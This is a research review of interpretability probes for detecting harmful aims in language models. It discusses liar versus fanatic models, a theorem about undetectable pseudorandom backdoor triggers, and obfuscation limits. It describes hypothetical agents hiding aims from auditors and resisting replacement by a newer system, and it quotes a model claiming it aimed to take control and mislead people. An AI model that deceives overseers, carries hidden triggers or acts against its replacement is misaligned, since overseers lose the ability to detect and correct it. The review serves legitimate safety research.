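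A probe's failure to find a distinction is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that a probe gives only a lower bound on what a model represents. A successful probe shows that the distinction is there, but a distinction may also exist in a form that the probe can't read. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that internal states can distinguish two models that behave identically in every test, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone can verify a model's alignment.

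### Aims without inner conflict

Deception probes look for a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it says or does. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (March 2026), Kristiyan Haralambiev argues that some harmful models have no such conflict. These "fanatics" have only one objective, which is harmful, and represent their harmful acts as right, whereas a "liar" has different representations of its real objective and the one it professes.

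Haralambiev gives the example of a model that tells users it hates them when they ask about losing weight. The liar represents this reply as hostile and unhelpful, while the fanatic represents the diet industry as predatory and its own hostility as protecting the user. In an experiment with small models trained towards these two types, deception probes flagged the liar almost every time and the fanatic far less often.

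This argument depends partly on its definitions. Haralambiev defines a liar as a model whose activations allow an efficient test for deceptive behaviour, so liars are detectable by definition. A real model with a concealed aim might not meet that definition. The definition of a fanatic removes only one possible signal, and its activations could still represent that its reply will upset the user or that its developers would object.

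A deception probe might still miss those signals because of aliasing, if every harmful example in its training data also contains a lie.

It also matters whether the fanatic has to hide its aim. A model can be sure that it is right and still lie about what it is trying to do because it expects people to stop it. Its denial would then be a deliberate lie, even though its harmful act involved no conflict.

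| The model's view of its harmful aim | Its answer when asked about the aim | What a lie detector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Denies it | The lie |
| Right, but developers would object | Denies it | The lie in the denial, but nothing in the act |
| Right, with no reason to hide it | Admits it | Nothing, but the answer reveals the aim |
| Not aware of having it | Denies it sincerely | Nothing |

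The last case is the hardest for a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They therefore recommend that auditors also look for harmful goals directly. The second case is also a problem if nobody asks the right question.

### The theorem on pseudorandom triggers

Haralambiev also makes the stronger claim that no efficient probe can detect a fanatic if the trigger for its harmful behaviour is complex enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, F. Anyone with the secret key k can quickly compute F_k(x) for any input x, but without the key, no efficient program can tell the outputs from coin flips. Much of cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

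In the simplest version, the model misbehaves on x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. The theorem states that no efficient program with access to the model can learn to predict misbehaviour on new inputs noticeably better than by guessing. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that such a predictor exists.
2. Take a sealed box that contains either F_k or a truly random function. Use it to imitate the model, misbehaving whenever the first bit of the box's output is 1.
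3. Let the predictor study the imitation, then compare its predictions on new inputs with the box's outputs.
4. If the box contains a random function, the predictor will be right about half the time. If it contains F_k, the predictor will do better.
5. The predictor's accuracy therefore reveals what is in the box. But no efficient program can do this if F is pseudorandom, so the predictor can't exist.

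This works for a predictor that sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In the appendix, Haralambiev extends the result to probes, arguing that computing the activations and applying the probe are both efficient, so together they would make an efficient predictor of the kind the theorem rules out.

The extension fails at step 2 because imitating the model for a probe requires supplying its activations as well as its replies. The activations depend on the key, because the model uses the key to determine whether to misbehave, and someone with only the sealed box doesn't have the key. If someone could compute the activations without the key, the proof would work, but those activations couldn't contain the result that the model acts on.

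A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Suppose one coordinate of the activation just before the reply is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe on that coordinate always detects whether the trigger is present, and a few labelled examples are enough to train it, however strong the cryptography is.

Real models needn't store the result so neatly, but they must compute it before they can act on it. At the end of the network, the log-odds between two possible next words are a linear function of the rescaled activation. If harmful replies always begin with one word and harmless replies with another, a linear probe at that point can distinguish them. The probe might give very little warning, since the model could keep the result in a form that is hard to read until the last layers.

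The appendix acknowledges part of this problem. It treats the model's computation of the trigger as a black box, assuming that the weights hide how it works. That the result also holds for people who can inspect the model is left as a conjecture. Proving it would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) likewise distinguishes between hiding a backdoor from people who can only query a model and hiding it from people who can examine its weights. Methods that use obfuscation to hide a backdoor from people who can examine the weights remain far from practical, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

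Obfuscation sets a worst-case limit on detection. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes what a function does on one randomly chosen input, and a defender tries to recognise that input when it arrives. If obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all functions that a reasonably small circuit can compute. An efficient defence does exist for types of function that a program can learn efficiently. These results concern what a deliberate attacker could build, and don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

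Haralambiev's proof also doesn't depend on the model's beliefs, so the theorem applies equally to a liar with a pseudorandom trigger. The fanatic in the example has a simple trigger, since a keyword search would find most questions about weight loss. A model that misbehaved on half of all inputs would quickly fail ordinary tests, even if nobody could predict which inputs would set it off. Haralambiev suggests that training models to rationalise their behaviour pushes their triggers towards the complexity of a pseudorandom one, but lists how complex they really are as an open question.

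The simpler argument doesn't need the theorem. A probe that detects only conflict will miss a model that has none, however simple its trigger.

### What a long-term scheme requires

Haralambiev also cites evidence that any kind of reading may stop tracking what it used to track if developers use it as a training target.

The most dangerous aims may be easier to detect. Cooney and colleagues argue that a model may need to be aware of its aim in many contexts to follow a sophisticated plan across separate conversations without getting caught. For example, an agent trying to prevent a newer system from replacing it would have to recognise that an edit to a deployment script, an auditor's question and a request to summarise the newer system's test results are all relevant to that aim. This applies to a fanatic as well as a liar. The aim could therefore be detectable at many points, including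 those where the model says nothing false.

A weak detector can be useful if it checks many steps. Suppose a detector flags 5% of an agent's steps when the agent has the aim and 1% when it doesn't, and that the flags are independent. Over 100 steps, a rule that requires at least four flags would identify about 74% of agents with the aim and misidentify about 2% of the others. Real errors tend to cluster, though, as they did in the model organisms, and extra steps won't help if the aim belongs to a persona that isn't active during the audit.

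The argument also assumes that a coherent plan requires an explicit representation of the aim. Smith and colleagues question this with the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program needn't have a feature for "discovered attack", because each one may emerge separately from its search through possible moves. A model's behaviour could similarly serve an aim that no single direction represents, though Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible for language models. An agent could also keep its plan in written notes and consult them when necessary, but then a monitor could read the notes.

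Current models with harmful tendencies may not be coherent enough for the argument to apply. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly. One model wrote in one reply that it aimed to take control and mislead people about its capabilities, and in another that it had no hidden goals. The denial could be a lie, or it could come from the original model's harmless behavior. If both replies follow the same prompt, they start from identical activations, so a reading at the end of the prompt could at most indicate how likely each reply is.

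Detecting aims therefore requires different training data from detecting lies. Researchers would need to compare models or contexts in which an aim is present with ones in which it is absent, rather than honest statements with false ones. The data should include cases where the model pursues the aim openly and truthfully. The reading should be high across unrelated tasks that serve the aim, and low when the model only reads or writes about someone else who has it. Changing the activations behind the reading should also change the model's choices in all those tasks, not just its answer when asked what it wants.
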